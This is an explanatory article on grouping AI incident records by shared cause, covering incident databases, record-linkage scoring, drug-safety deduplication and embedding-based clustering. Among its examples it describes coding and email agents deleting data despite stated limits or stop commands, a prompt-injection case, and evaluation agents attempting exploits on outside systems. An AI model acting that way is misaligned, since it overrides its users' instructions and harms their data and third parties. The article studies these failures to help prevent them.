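# Linking AI Incidents by Shared Cause

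## What it means for two AI incidents to be linked

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system plays a part in harm or near harm. For example, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, or a software agent deletes files that its user wanted to keep. Several organisations collect public accounts of such events so that developers can learn from them. To link two incidents is to claim that their records belong together, and that claim needs a good reason behind it. Most collections arrange their records by what happened, to whom and with which product. This arrangement suits a reader who wants every robotaxi collision. It is much less useful to an engineer who wants every failure that one repair would have prevented, because those failures may be scattered across unrelated headings and listed alongside incidents that share only their outcome.

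### The public collections

McGregor began working on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in late 2018, according to his *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026). Anyone may submit a report, and human editors decide whether it concerns a new event or one already in the database. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) gives totals of 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents for March 2026, about four reports per incident. By mid-November, incident IDs had reached 1828, which is higher than the number of incidents because editors retire the IDs of duplicate records.

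AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent public-interest repository with a wider scope that covers controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI. It too accepts public submissions, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, relies on the news instead. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, and language models then pick out the events that qualify. In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,565 entries, more than ten times the AIID's total. The two totals are not directly comparable,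 because the OECD also counts hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. Its models classify hazards broadly. For example, one entry for 2 December 2026 consists of Elon Musk warning that AI might wipe out humanity, with death listed as the type of harm.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to label incidents from the AIID by risk, cause, harm and severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker covers 1,600 incidents. Because the tracker gathers no reports of its own, a pattern that appears in both it and the AIID is one piece of evidence, not two. The tracker also inherits any bias in what people choose to submit to the AIID.

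### Reports, incidents and near misses

An incident is an event, and a report is one document that describes it, such as a news article, a complaint or a court filing. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) instruct editors to keep the two separate, so a second newspaper's story, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response becomes another report on the existing incident.

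Deciding where one incident ends is harder. The AIID assigns a single number, 1585, to the reported case in which Discord's automated moderation wrongly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images. Another editor could justify counting each ban as a separate incident. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure counts once or many times among the field's open problems. Any tally of linked incidents depends on the answer, so readers can learn little from a tally without knowing what it counts as one incident.

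A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD files potential harm under hazards, while the AIID admits some near misses as incidents, under the name "near harm", but only where something outside the system prevented the outcome. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power belongs in the database, but a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not. The rule keeps the database to a manageable size, but it makes causes harder to find, because both robots may have had the same fault and usually only the first is recorded.

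### Four claims that a link can make

In March 2026 two delivery robots reportedly crashed into bus shelters in Chicago, one belonging to Serve Robotics on 22 March and one belonging to a different company, Coco, on 24 March. The AIID numbered the incidents 1567 and 1568. It seems natural to call them linked, but it isn't clear in what sense.

The simplest claim a link can make is that two records describe the same event, which dates, places and names usually settle. The Serve and Coco records have different dates and companies, so they describe separate events. They would be repeated failures of the same system only if the two companies turned out to share a component. The two incidents plainly involve the same kind of harm, but they may not have the same cause. According to the title of the Serve record, the robot failed to detect glass. The title of the Coco record gives no cause. That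 robot may also have failed to detect the glass, or it may have lost track of its position, or its brakes may have failed.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes accidents involving the same vehicle models in which one car braked unexpectedly on a highway and another misread a stop sign. These accidents involve the same system but have different causes. The AIID classifies a separate event as a variant of a known incident if the two match in system, causes and harm, but editors can do this only when they know the causes. Paeth and colleagues found that reports of vehicle accidents often lack the technical detail needed to tell one failure from another.

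That gap appears throughout the record. According to Krawczyk and colleagues, AIID editors reliably fill in the title, description, date, deployer, harmed parties and system. These fields make up the surface description, which covers what happened, where, to whom and with what, but not why. They are enough to support a claim that two incidents involve the same event, system or harm. Labels for causes are optional, and editors apply them inconsistently. Often there is no published cause to label. When an autonomous bus struck a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on 9 November 2026, the city reported the time, the place, the number of passengers and that the bus had swerved before the collision, but said the cause was unknown pending an investigation. Companies often know more than they publish. McGregor argues that they are best placed to understand why a system failed but also have the strongest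 reason not to write it down, because a candid account of a harm may become evidence in a lawsuit.

### Four invented reports

The four reports below are invented because real records contain too little detail to clearly show the difference between a similar story and a similar cause. Later sections also use these reports.

- **Report A (invented).** A coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on a user's behalf, deletes a company's production database although the company has told it that a freeze on changes is in force.
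- **Report B (invented).** A second article, by another outlet, covers the deletion in report A.
- **Report C (invented).** An email assistant empties a user's archive after the user asked it only to suggest messages for deletion.
- **Report D (invented).** A coding agent deletes a database because a web page that it read contained planted instructions to do so.

Reports A and B describe the same event, even if the two journalists tell it differently. Counting them as two incidents would double the apparent frequency of the failure.

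A and D had different causes, though any collection would probably group them together because in both a coding agent deleted a database and a company lost data. In A, the agent overrode a clear limit. In D, an outsider used an attack called prompt injection, planting text that the agent mistook for a command.

Reports A and C share almost no vocabulary. A is about engineers and a production system, and C is about a person and a mailbox, so a collection sorted by industry or type of harm would separate them. But in both, someone stated a limit on what the system was allowed to do, and the system exceeded it. Report C loosely resembles a real case, AIID Incident 1542. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent, an AI assistant that can act on a user's accounts, reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite her commands to stop.

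None of the four invented reports includes a product name, so it is unclear whether A, C and D describe repeated failures of one system, but an analyst can still compare their causes.

### Shared cause as a matter of intervention

Two incidents share a cause if one change would have prevented both or made both less likely. This definition extends a but-for test that the AIID already applies to single incidents. To decide whether an AI system belongs in an incident, Atherton and McGregor have editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's action, output or omission. That test considers only the removal of the AI system, while the definition also allows other changes. The definition is firmer than saying "the same thing happened underneath", because a determined reader could redescribe A and D until they matched as well.

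In symbols, let p(A) be the chance of incident A as things stood and pₓ(A) its chance after some change x. Then A and C share a cause with respect to x when pₓ(A) < p(A) and pₓ(C) < p(C). Whether A and C share a cause therefore depends on x. Here is how four possible changes would have affected the invented incidents, with B left out because it describes the same incident as A.

| Change | A: database deleted despite freeze | C: archive emptied | D: database deleted after planted instructions |
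|---|---|---|---|
| Train models to keep to limits that users state | Less likely | Less likely | No clear effect |
| Screen web pages for planted instructions | No effect | No effect | Less likely |
| Deny coding agents the right to delete databases | Prevented | No effect | Prevented |
| Require a person to confirm each deletion | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |

The first change pairs A with C. The third pairs A with D, the two that looked alike but had different triggers. A confirmation step would have stopped all three, if the person asked had read the request and refused it. So we can't say whether A and D have the same cause until someone names a change. Two analysts who disagree about it may agree on every fact but have different repairs in mind, one to training and the other to permissions.

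This definition lets too many incidents count as sharing a cause. Switching off every AI agent in the world would have prevented A, C and D, but also thousands of other incidents, so linking them this way is uninformative. To be useful, the definition should only count changes that somebody could actually make and that leave the systems able to do their work. Even with this restriction, incidents can share a cause to different degrees. A change that cuts the chance of one incident from 90% to 10% and of another from 90% to 89% satisfies the inequalities, but an engineer would not say it prevents the second.

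The confirmation step covers everything in the table because it acts at the moment of deletion, whatever went wrong before. Having the most entries in its row does not show that it addresses the "real" cause. It would not change a model's tendency to override stated limits. The same model might later send a message or move money, and a confirmation step for deletions would not interrupt it. An operator who wants no more lost databases has good reason to install the step first, but a developer worried about what the model will do with wider powers has more reason to care about the link between A and C.

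### Why the choice of link matters

A repair has to address the cause of an incident. Suppose a developer links A and D because their stories match, traces D to a planted web page, and builds a filter for planted instructions. Even if the filter works perfectly, A will happen again because it had a different cause.

Broad categories make the mistake easy. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incident numbers that the AIID added between May and July 2026 into ten themes. One theme, with 11 entries, covers agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. It includes the agent that reportedly ignored Yue's commands to stop, a trading bot that reportedly transferred $200,000 in tokens after a user fed it a prompt in Morse code, and an attack on a production database by a ransomware operation driven by a language model. A developer could make the first agent heed a stop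 command and the trading bot ignore commands from strangers. In the third case the model may have done just what the attackers wanted, so a different defence is needed. Atherton presents the themes as editorial groupings and warns against reading them as frequencies, partly because their sizes reflect what the editors happened to research. For example, a cluster of incidents from Kosovo came from his own search of the local press.

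The opposite error is harder to notice. If 18 of those 148 incidents had come from systems overriding a stated limit, with two in each of nine themes, they would have made up 12% of the batch. As a category of their own, they would have tied for fourth among the themes, level with robotaxis and other machines in the physical world. But someone reading theme by theme would have seen two odd cases among 27 scams, two more among 25 political influence operations, and so on, and would have had no reason to add them up.

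In the summer of 2026, learning about one failure helped developers find others like it. OpenAI ran a security evaluation without sufficient safeguards, and its models compromised the systems of another AI company. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

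That autumn the AI Incident Database added Incident 1828. In late October, agents that the firm Trajectory Labs was running in alignment evaluations had attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch did not name the models or their developers because it had not verified which were involved, so readers cannot tell from its account whether any of these systems had failed before. But an investigator can still link this incident to the one at OpenAI, because an evaluation environment with no route to outside systems would probably have prevented both.

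## Merging several reports of one event

Suppose twelve news outlets cover the deleted database in report A. A collection that treats every article as an incident will list twelve deletions. These will look like strong evidence of a recurring cause, because accounts of one event tend to agree about why it happened. An analyst therefore has to find the duplicates (second and later reports of an event already on record) before asking whether different incidents share a cause.

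Drug regulators have struggled with duplicate reports for decades. They collect reports of suspected side effects and search them for signals, patterns that justify an investigation but do not prove a cause. *Duplicate detection in adverse drug reaction surveillance* (Norén, Orre and colleagues, 2007) notes that a statistical search can flag a drug from only three reports, so even one or two duplicates can matter. It mentions a review of 141 American reports linking quinine to a loss of blood platelets, 28 of which were duplicates. *‘Extreme Duplication’ in the US FDA Adverse Events Reporting System Database* (Hauben, Reich and colleagues, 2007) describes a worse case, in which most of the reports pairing one drug with one reaction were duplicates and together produced a large signal.

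Duplicates are most common for events that attract attention. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (Kiguba, Isabirye and colleagues, 2024) gives a duplication rate of 2.5% for reports that reached the World Health Organization's database between 2000 and 2010, but 11% among reports from published literature and 5% among those with fatal outcomes. AI incident databases get most of their material from the press, which may publish dozens of articles about one death but one or none about a minor failure, so the imbalance is probably greater there.

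### Scoring a pair of records

The usual way to find duplicates is to compare records two at a time and score each pair. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) sets out the mathematics for recognising the same person, object or event in two files when either file might contain errors.

The method uses two probabilities for each field, such as the date. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same event. It is less than 1 because people make mistakes when recording events. The second, u, is the chance that the field agrees when the records describe different events. A field adds log₂(m/u) to the score if it agrees and log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative, if it disagrees. A missing field adds nothing. Each point, or bit, doubles the odds that the two records describe the same event.

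Here are invented values for three fields in an AI incident database.

| Field | m | u | Bits if it agrees | Bits if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 0.95 | 0.05 | +4.25 | −4.25 |
| Date | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.49 | −3.31 |
| Harm type | 0.80 | 0.20 | +2.00 | −2.00 |

If all three agree, the pair scores about 12.7 bits, which multiplies the odds of a match by 6,840. But the starting odds are very low. If a new article has one true partner among roughly 10,000 existing records, its odds of matching any particular record start at 1 to 10,000. Multiplying by 6,840 raises them to 0.684 to 1, or a 41% chance of a match.

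An unrelated record agrees on vendor, date and harm type with probability 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 1 in 10,000, so about one of the 10,000 unrelated records will agree on all three by chance. The true partner agrees on all three with probability 0.684. An editor who finds a record that agrees on all three is therefore slightly more likely to have found an unrelated record than the true partner.

If the city also agrees, with m at 0.9 and u at 0.02, the odds of a match rise by a factor of 45 and the chance of a match reaches 97%. If the date disagrees instead and there is no city to compare, the chance falls below 0.1%.

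Fellegi and Sunter's rule sorts pairs using two thresholds. Pairs above the upper one become links, pairs below the lower one become non-links, and a person examines those in between. The pair with a 41% chance belongs in that middle group. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for fixed rates of false and missed links, ranking pairs by m/u leaves the fewest for a person to examine.

The method also needs a way to avoid comparing every pair of records, since ten thousand records make about 50 million pairs. Fellegi and Sunter therefore discuss blocking, which means dividing the records into groups, for example by vendor, and comparing only within each group. However, a duplicate listed under the wrong vendor is then never compared with the record it duplicates.

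Adding up the bits is correct only if the fields are independent, both among true pairs and among false ones. AI incidents often break this condition. Two unrelated crashes involving the same robotaxi company will usually agree on harm type as well as vendor, so once an editor knows the vendors match, a match on harm type adds almost no evidence. If harm type adds nothing in the invented example, the chance of a match drops from 41% to 15%. Separate incidents can also easily agree on several fields by accident. The records of the two Chicago delivery robots match on city, machine and harm and nearly match on date, so without the company names a program could reasonably have merged them.

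### Duplicates in the WHO's drug database

VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected reactions to medicines and vaccines, held 44 million reports in January 2026. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden searches it for duplicates with a program called vigiMatch. The program's original method comes from the 2007 paper by Norén and colleagues.

Many earlier programs gave agreement on a field the same weight whatever the value, although Fellegi and Sunter had shown that agreement on a rare surname should count for more than agreement on a common one. Norén and colleagues applied the same idea to drugs, reactions and countries. Suppose a share β of all reports has a certain value. If nobody made errors, two reports of the same case would both have it with probability β, and two unrelated reports would both have it with probability β². The first probability is 1/β times the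 second, so agreement gets a weight of log₂(1/β) bits. The weight is 1 bit for a value that appears in half of all reports and about 10 bits for one that appears in one report in a thousand. The full formula also allows for errors and blanks. In the WHO data of the time, agreement on country had a weight of 1.03 bits for two reports from the United States and 18.45 bits for two from Iceland.

The penalty for a mismatch depends on the field but not on the value. Doctors often describe the same reaction in different words, so the penalty is only 0.68 bits for a mismatched reaction, compared with 2.30 bits for a mismatched drug. For dates and ages, the method gives some credit to values that are close.

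One test of this method used 1,559 Norwegian reports, which contained 19 known duplicates. The threshold was 37.6 bits, about three times the score in the invented example, partly because each report had some three million possible partners. The program flagged 17 pairs, and 12 of them were known duplicates. Its precision (the share of flagged pairs that are real duplicates) was 71%, and its recall (the share of real duplicates that it flags) was 63%.

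The pair with the highest score was not on the list of known duplicates, but the Norwegian centre confirmed that two physicians at one hospital had each reported the same case. The ages were 50 and 51, the dates were ten days apart, and none of the reactions matched, but both reports listed the same six drugs, which doctors rarely prescribe together. Three other flagged pairs described separate events. They came from one dentist who had reported the same reaction to the same drug in three patients, with the same date for each. An AI database would have the same problem whenever one researcher submits a batch of similar failures on one day.

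When Norén and colleagues ran the program on the whole database, it flagged more than 50,000 suspected duplicates. They were more concerned that over 900,000 reports, more than 30% of the total, contained too little information to reach the threshold even when compared with an identical copy. Better scoring would not have helped with those reports, because the missing details have to come from whoever files them.

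The latest version, which Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, corrects how the older program used rarity. The older program gave a high weight to a match on a country with few reports, which in effect lowered the threshold for that whole country, even though such a country does not necessarily send more duplicates. It also judged a drug's rarity from worldwide figures, although a drug that is rare worldwide may be common in one country. For one African country with 19,042 reports, the older version flagged 42,933 pairs, and a doctor who checked 15 of them found no duplicates. The new version flagged 409 pairs, and 6 of the 15 that the doctor checked were duplicates. For a second African country, none of the 15 checked pairs from the older version were duplicates, compared with 13 of 15 from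 the new version.

A program that detects duplicate AI incidents could easily make the same mistake. If it learned its weights from the whole AIID, it would treat Kosovo as a rare value and flag any two incidents from Atherton's search of the Kosovo press as probable duplicates.

Barrett and colleagues dropped the country field and calculated the rarity of drugs and reactions within each country. They also extracted dates from the free text of reports, and trained separate models for drugs and vaccines on pairs that people had labelled. Their program rejects any pair whose ages, sexes and dates, taken together, count against a match, however strongly the drug and reaction agree. An AI database could similarly refuse to merge records that agree only on the product and the harm. Reports A and D, which describe deleted databases with different triggers, would then stay separate unless other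 evidence linked them.

To measure precision, the researchers fed random pairs of reports to each model until it had flagged 100 as duplicates, and the doctor then judged those. For the drug model, this took 20.5 billion pairs. Of its 100 flagged pairs, 54 were duplicates, compared with 41 for the older version and 92 for the vaccine model. On test sets from several national regulators and the Uppsala centre, recall ranged from 40% to 86% for drugs and from 80% to 85% for vaccines. The older version's recall on drugs ranged from 24% to 53%.

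True duplicates made up only a few pairs in every billion, so a precision of 54% after two decades of work is better than it may seem. Many of the false alarms were related in some other way. Even so, a match alone doesn't justify deleting a report, and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Deduplication through vigiMatch* describes the flagged pairs only as suspected duplicates.

### From news articles to incidents

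Unlike drug reports, news articles don't arrive as forms with fields, so anyone merging them must first extract the fields from the text. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published attempt to do this for AI incidents. Its sources include the AIID, the AIAAIC repository, a public archive of 674 million news articles and a licensed collection of Chinese news.

Keyword filters and a language model reduced this material to about 777,000 reports about AI risks. The model then extracted from each report the AI system, the people or organisations involved, the time and place, what happened, the stated cause and the result. The researchers kept a report for merging only if it identified a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system and either a time or a place. This test removed most opinion pieces and policy discussions, leaving 264,776 reports. It also removed some genuine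 accounts of events, keeping 76% of those in a hand-labelled sample.

RiskNet then searches for reports that may describe the same event. It represents each report by two embeddings, one for the full article and one for only the extracted fields. An embedding is a list of numbers, and two lists are close together when the model treats the texts as similar. The full article preserves details that the extraction missed, while the fields leave out background material that could make two unrelated articles look alike. For each report, RiskNet retrieves the 150 nearest neighbours under each embedding, so it has at most 300 candidates to examine instead of more than a quarter of a million.

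A classifier then estimates the probability that a report and a candidate describe the same event. One part works much like Fellegi and Sunter's scoring: it checks whether seven category fields agree, measures how similar ten text fields are, and adds up the results with weights learned from examples. The other part is a neural network that can take combinations of fields into account. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on reports that the AIID and AIAAIC had already assigned to incidents. For each true pair, they supplied three false pairs chosen because they looked similar.

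One of the ten text fields is the stated cause. Including it makes sense for merging articles, since two accounts of one crash should give the same explanation. But it also makes separate incidents with the same cause look more alike, and an analyst of recurring failures most needs to keep those incidents apart.

### Chained matches

Once articles have been matched in pairs, the pairs must be grouped into incidents. The obvious way is to join all connected articles, so that if one article matches a second and the second matches a third, all three are treated as describing one incident. This would be correct if every match were correct.

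Suppose a magazine publishes a round-up of AI agents that destroyed data, covering both the ignored freeze in report A and the planted instructions in report D. The round-up resembles both reports, so a classifier may match it to each. Joining all connected reports then puts A and D in the same incident, even though the classifier never matched them to each other. This is called chaining, and it can continue if another round-up connects D to an attack on a bank.

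When Zhang and colleagues tried this approach, it produced a single cluster of more than 260,000 reports. The final corpus has fewer than 265,000, so nearly all the reports had been merged into one event. A classifier can cause this without being very inaccurate, because even a few false links from each report to other events are enough to connect almost any two reports through a chain of links.

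The researchers switched to complete linkage, which lets a report join a cluster only if it matches every report already there. The round-up could still join A's cluster or D's, but it could no longer merge the two. Complete linkage produced 54,386 clusters, with an average of 4.87 reports each. The largest has 151 reports, and 16,197 clusters (30%) have only one. Drug safety research has made a similar change. Norén and colleagues grouped reports that were connected by a chain of matches. Barrett and colleagues required every report in a group to match every other when they counted how many reports would remain after removing duplicates.

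Under complete linkage, the classifier has to recognise every pair of articles about an event to keep them together, which gets harder as the number of articles grows. Five articles form ten pairs, and the twelve articles about report A form 66. If the classifier recognised 82% of true pairs and its misses were independent, it would get all ten pairs right only 14% of the time. Real misses are not independent, since one badly written article may account for most of them, but events with many articles are still the most likely to be split.

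### Measuring whether the merging worked

Zhang and colleagues tested the pairs and the clusters separately, and the results look very different. Among the pairs, the classifier found most of the true matches (recall 0.822), but about half of the 14,959 links it proposed were wrong (precision 0.506). It accepted any pair with an estimated probability of at least 0.20, which helps explain why there were so many false links.

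They also report an accuracy of 0.963, the share of test pairs that the classifier labelled correctly. This number is almost useless because fewer than 4% of the 244,489 test pairs were true matches, so a program that never linked anything would have scored about 0.962.

For the clusters, they compared the results with incidents that people had already grouped. If G is the set of reports in a reference incident and P is the set in a predicted cluster, their overlap score is

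S = 2|G ∩ P| / (|G| + |P|),

where the vertical bars count reports. The score is 1 when the two sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. A procedure named the Hungarian algorithm pairs each reference incident with a different cluster so that the total score is as high as possible. The final measure, the Hungarian macro-F1, is the average score per reference incident. RiskNet reached 0.895.

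A workflow with a pair precision of about one half still rebuilt most incidents well. Complete linkage explains much of this, because a false link does no damage unless the report also matches everything else in the cluster. But the measure also penalizes splitting an incident less than merging two. If the program splits an incident with four reports into a group of three and a group of one, the larger group scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 3), or 0.86, and the leftover report doesn't lower the score further. If the program merges two incidents of four reports each, the merged cluster scores 0.67 against either one. It can be paired with only one of them, so the other may score 0, which would make the average for the two 0.33.

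RiskNet produced 476 clusters from the test set's 351 reference incidents, 36% too many, so it split some incidents across several clusters. The average hides this splitting. If the full corpus has the same rate of splitting, its 54,386 clusters represent about 40,000 incidents. That estimate is uncertain because the test used reports from the AIID and AIAAIC, while about two-thirds of the full corpus comes from the licensed Chinese collection, where writing habits, republishing and extraction quality may differ.

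A surplus of 36% is a serious error for someone searching for recurring causes. It is also uneven, because events with more coverage have more chances to split. A single famous failure could appear as four or five clusters with the same system and cause, making it look like a recurring failure.

### False merges and missed merges

For each new event that Event Registry supplies, the OECD's monitor retrieves the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model assesses whether the new event belongs with any of them. If none fits, the event becomes a new entry.

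The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. Four days cover most of the reporting on a crash, but not the lawsuit, the regulator's findings or the recall. These may well appear as new incidents, even though they are often the first documents to explain the cause.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, take the opposite view of late developments. They needed one list of incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD to check whether companies had disclosed risks to investors before those risks caused harm. Following the AIID, they treated later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident and counted a continuous episode as one incident.

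They first joined records that share an AIID number or a link to the same article. They then removed OECD entries in which no harm occurred or AI played no part. Next they grouped similarly worded records dated within 45 days of each other, using a similarity measure that gives unusual words more weight, much as vigiMatch does with unusual drugs. A language model then divided each of these candidate groups into incidents. They instructed it to keep apart separate events of the same kind, similar harms by different companies, and round-up articles, which removes the most obvious source of chaining.

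To protect the work of human editors, the procedure also barred the model from merging two AIID or AIAAIC records while dividing up a group. The model could merge them only after comparing the two records separately. If it judged them the same, it repeated the comparison twice without seeing its first answer, and the majority of the three answers decided. Merging left 9,001 incidents, of which 6,129 came from the OECD alone.

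The 45-day window makes the rule about later developments harder to apply. A news story about a lawsuit filed a year after the harm would normally fall outside the window, so it would join the right incident only if it shared a link with the original record or came up in one of the later comparisons.

Allmendinger and colleagues told the model to keep records separate when it was unsure, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". Their reasoning also applies to searches for repeated failures. Merging the records of the two Chicago robots would have removed the later crash, which was the only sign that the problem might extend beyond one company. An analyst reading the merged record would have no reason to suspect anything was missing.

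Drug regulators have reason to worry more about missing duplicates than about merging separate events, because they search millions of reports by computer and a few duplicates can trigger a false alarm. Someone studying AI incidents can deal with both problems by first storing doubtful records separately, then, when five records appear to show the same failure, reading all five and removing any duplicates before counting. Reading five records takes an afternoon at most, while finding every false merge would require reading the whole database.

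Cautious merging only works if people read the records before publishing counts. A chart built directly from the merged records will overstate how often things go wrong, most of all for the most famous failures.

### The same incident in two databases

Combining databases adds incidents but also duplicates. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between the AIID and AIAAIC for incidents with the word "agent" in the title. In June 2026, AIAAIC had 20 of these and the AIID had 16. Six appeared in both, or 20% of the 30 distinct incidents.

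This is good evidence that neither database is enough by itself. A reader would have missed 14 of the 30 incidents by using only the AIID, and 10 by using only AIAAIC. The small overlap also suggests that the two together are incomplete. AIAAIC had six of the AIID's 16 incidents, or 38%. If it includes 38% of all such incidents, its 20 imply a total of about 53. This estimate is rough because the numbers are very small, and it assumes that inclusion in one database is independent of inclusion in the other, when both depend on the press. An event that no newspaper covered is likely to be missing from both, so the real total may well be higher.

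The measured overlap depends on how well the records are matched, and another result from the same study suggests that matching is difficult. Wang and colleagues later used a broader search to collect 979 records about agents from the two databases, and found only 29 duplicates by comparing titles and descriptions. An overlap of 20% would have meant about 163 duplicates. The broader search may have brought in incidents that the databases do not share, but the work of Allmendinger and colleagues points to a large overlap. They ended up with 2,872 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC combined, whereas the two databases had held 3,754 records in June. They counted only incidents from 2016 onwards, which explains part of the difference, but hundreds of shared incidents probably account for much of it. Some of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues finally analysed may therefore be the same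 event under two titles.

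## Grouping incidents by text similarity

After merging the reports of each event, an analyst looks for separate events with the same cause. Most records have no reliable cause label, so researchers often compare the texts themselves, using software that groups similar records. This method recognises two accounts of the same event very well, but it is much worse at recognising separate events with the same cause, because most of the words in an incident report describe what happened and few, if any, explain why.

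### How a text becomes an embedding

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, usually with hundreds or thousands of entries. To make one, a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and adjusts that list based on the surrounding tokens, so "crash" gets different numbers in an article about cars than in one about share prices. The program then reduces these lists to a single one. Some programs average them, while others keep only the list for a special token that represents the whole text.

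Developers train these models on large collections of text so that passages used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The main attraction is that the method takes little computation. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer, 2026) explains that the model has to process each text only once, and that comparing any two afterwards takes only simple arithmetic.

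The usual comparison is cosine similarity. For two embeddings x and y, it is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1, and it is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction.

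In an ordinary embedding, a single dimension rarely has a meaning that a person could name. An analyst can therefore see from a high similarity score that two texts are alike, but not in what respect.

Analysts use these scores in two main ways. The first is a nearest-neighbour search, which takes one record and returns the records most similar to it. RiskNet uses this kind of search to collect candidates for merging. The search always returns records, even if none in the database are related to the query.

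Clustering sorts the whole collection at once. DBSCAN, a widely used density-based method, takes a radius and a minimum number of records. A record with enough others within the radius is a core record. Core records within the radius of each other join the same cluster, along with any other records within the radius of a core record. The rest are labelled "noise". A related method, HDBSCAN, tries many radii and keeps the clusters that persist. Neither method requires the analyst to choose the number of clusters in advance, but the minimum size can hide a recurring failure early on. If a cluster needs five records, three incidents with the same cause can't form one on their own, and all three may be labelled noise.

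### Matching a report to its own incident

In 2022 three students at Oregon State University built an embedding tool for the AIID's editors, who used it to check whether a new submission described an incident already on file. The tool, described in *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* (Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson, 2022), ran Longformer, a language model for long documents, on the first 2,000 tokens of each report. It averaged the embeddings of each incident's reports, then listed the incidents with the highest cosine similarity to the new text. When the students took reports out of the database and used the tool to match them to incidents, it found the right incident about 94% of the time. It did worse on texts of a few sentences, and the students suspected that it gave lower scores to incidents with few reports.

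Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, ran a much fuller test on the October 2024 version of the AIID, which had 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. Their program joined the title and description of each record, removed very common words, computed an embedding, and ranked all the incidents by their similarity to a given report. They used 75% of the reports to fine-tune the embedding models (train them further on this task), 12.5% to adjust the models, and the remaining 12.5%, or 475 reports, to test them.

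The best model, an embedding model, ranked the correct incident among its top three for 98.2% of test reports, compared with 58.4% for BM25, a standard method that scores texts by the keywords they share. On a stricter measure that gives full credit for first place, half for second and a third for third, the embedding model averaged 0.963, which implies that it ranked the correct incident first for about 95% of the reports.

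Some of this advantage came from training. BM25 had no training on the AIID, and adding machine-written queries to it raised its score to 70.4%. But fine-tuning alone was not enough. Two fine-tuned models of another type, which read the report and the incident together, reached only 51.3% and 66.6%.

The best model's score fell to 77.2% with titles alone, but long descriptions did no better than short ones. Reports shorter than the median scored 98.9% and the rest 97.3%, perhaps because long articles contain more background about other events. In a separate experiment, Russo and colleagues enlarged the training set from 571 reports to 2,855. The score rose from 92.1% to 95.3%, though it dipped to 88.3% at an intermediate size.

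Such a tool could save an editor a lot of time, though the test was somewhat easier than an editor's job. Every test report belonged to an incident already in the database, so the program never had to recognise a new one. The researchers also split the data by report, and the average incident had more than four reports, so the model had probably trained on other reports about most of the incidents in the test.

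For anyone interested in causes, the more important limit is that the correct answer was always the event the report described, never another event with the same cause. If an event with the same cause had pushed the correct incident out of the top three, it would have counted against the model. Russo and colleagues call their test reports "variants", which can mislead readers on this point because the AIID reserves that word for separate events. They do warn that a method based only on text similarity may miss causal mechanisms that a report doesn't describe.

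Fine-tuning on this task might even make a model worse at finding shared causes. A model has to give weight to names, dates and places to tell one robotaxi crash from another, but incidents with the same cause usually share none of these.

### Similar wording, different causes

Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer wanted to know whether embeddings could help grade physics exams, so they built a small test that separates wording from error. They wrote five differently phrased, correct statements about the work done by a Carnot engine (an idealised heat engine). They made three flawed copies of each statement, using the same three errors every time. One error was using Celsius temperatures where the formula needs absolute temperatures. This gave them 20 statements, which they could group by phrasing or by error.

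The embeddings, from an OpenAI model, grouped the statements by phrasing. Each correct statement was close to its own flawed copies, and those copies were far from other statements with the same error. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer also subtracted the average of all 20 embeddings from each one, to remove what the statements had in common. This made the grouping by phrasing even clearer.

The test used just 20 statements and was deliberately hard, since the flawed copies differ from the originals by only a few words. But incident reports can also differ this little. Reports A and D may differ only by one sentence about a freeze or a planted instruction.

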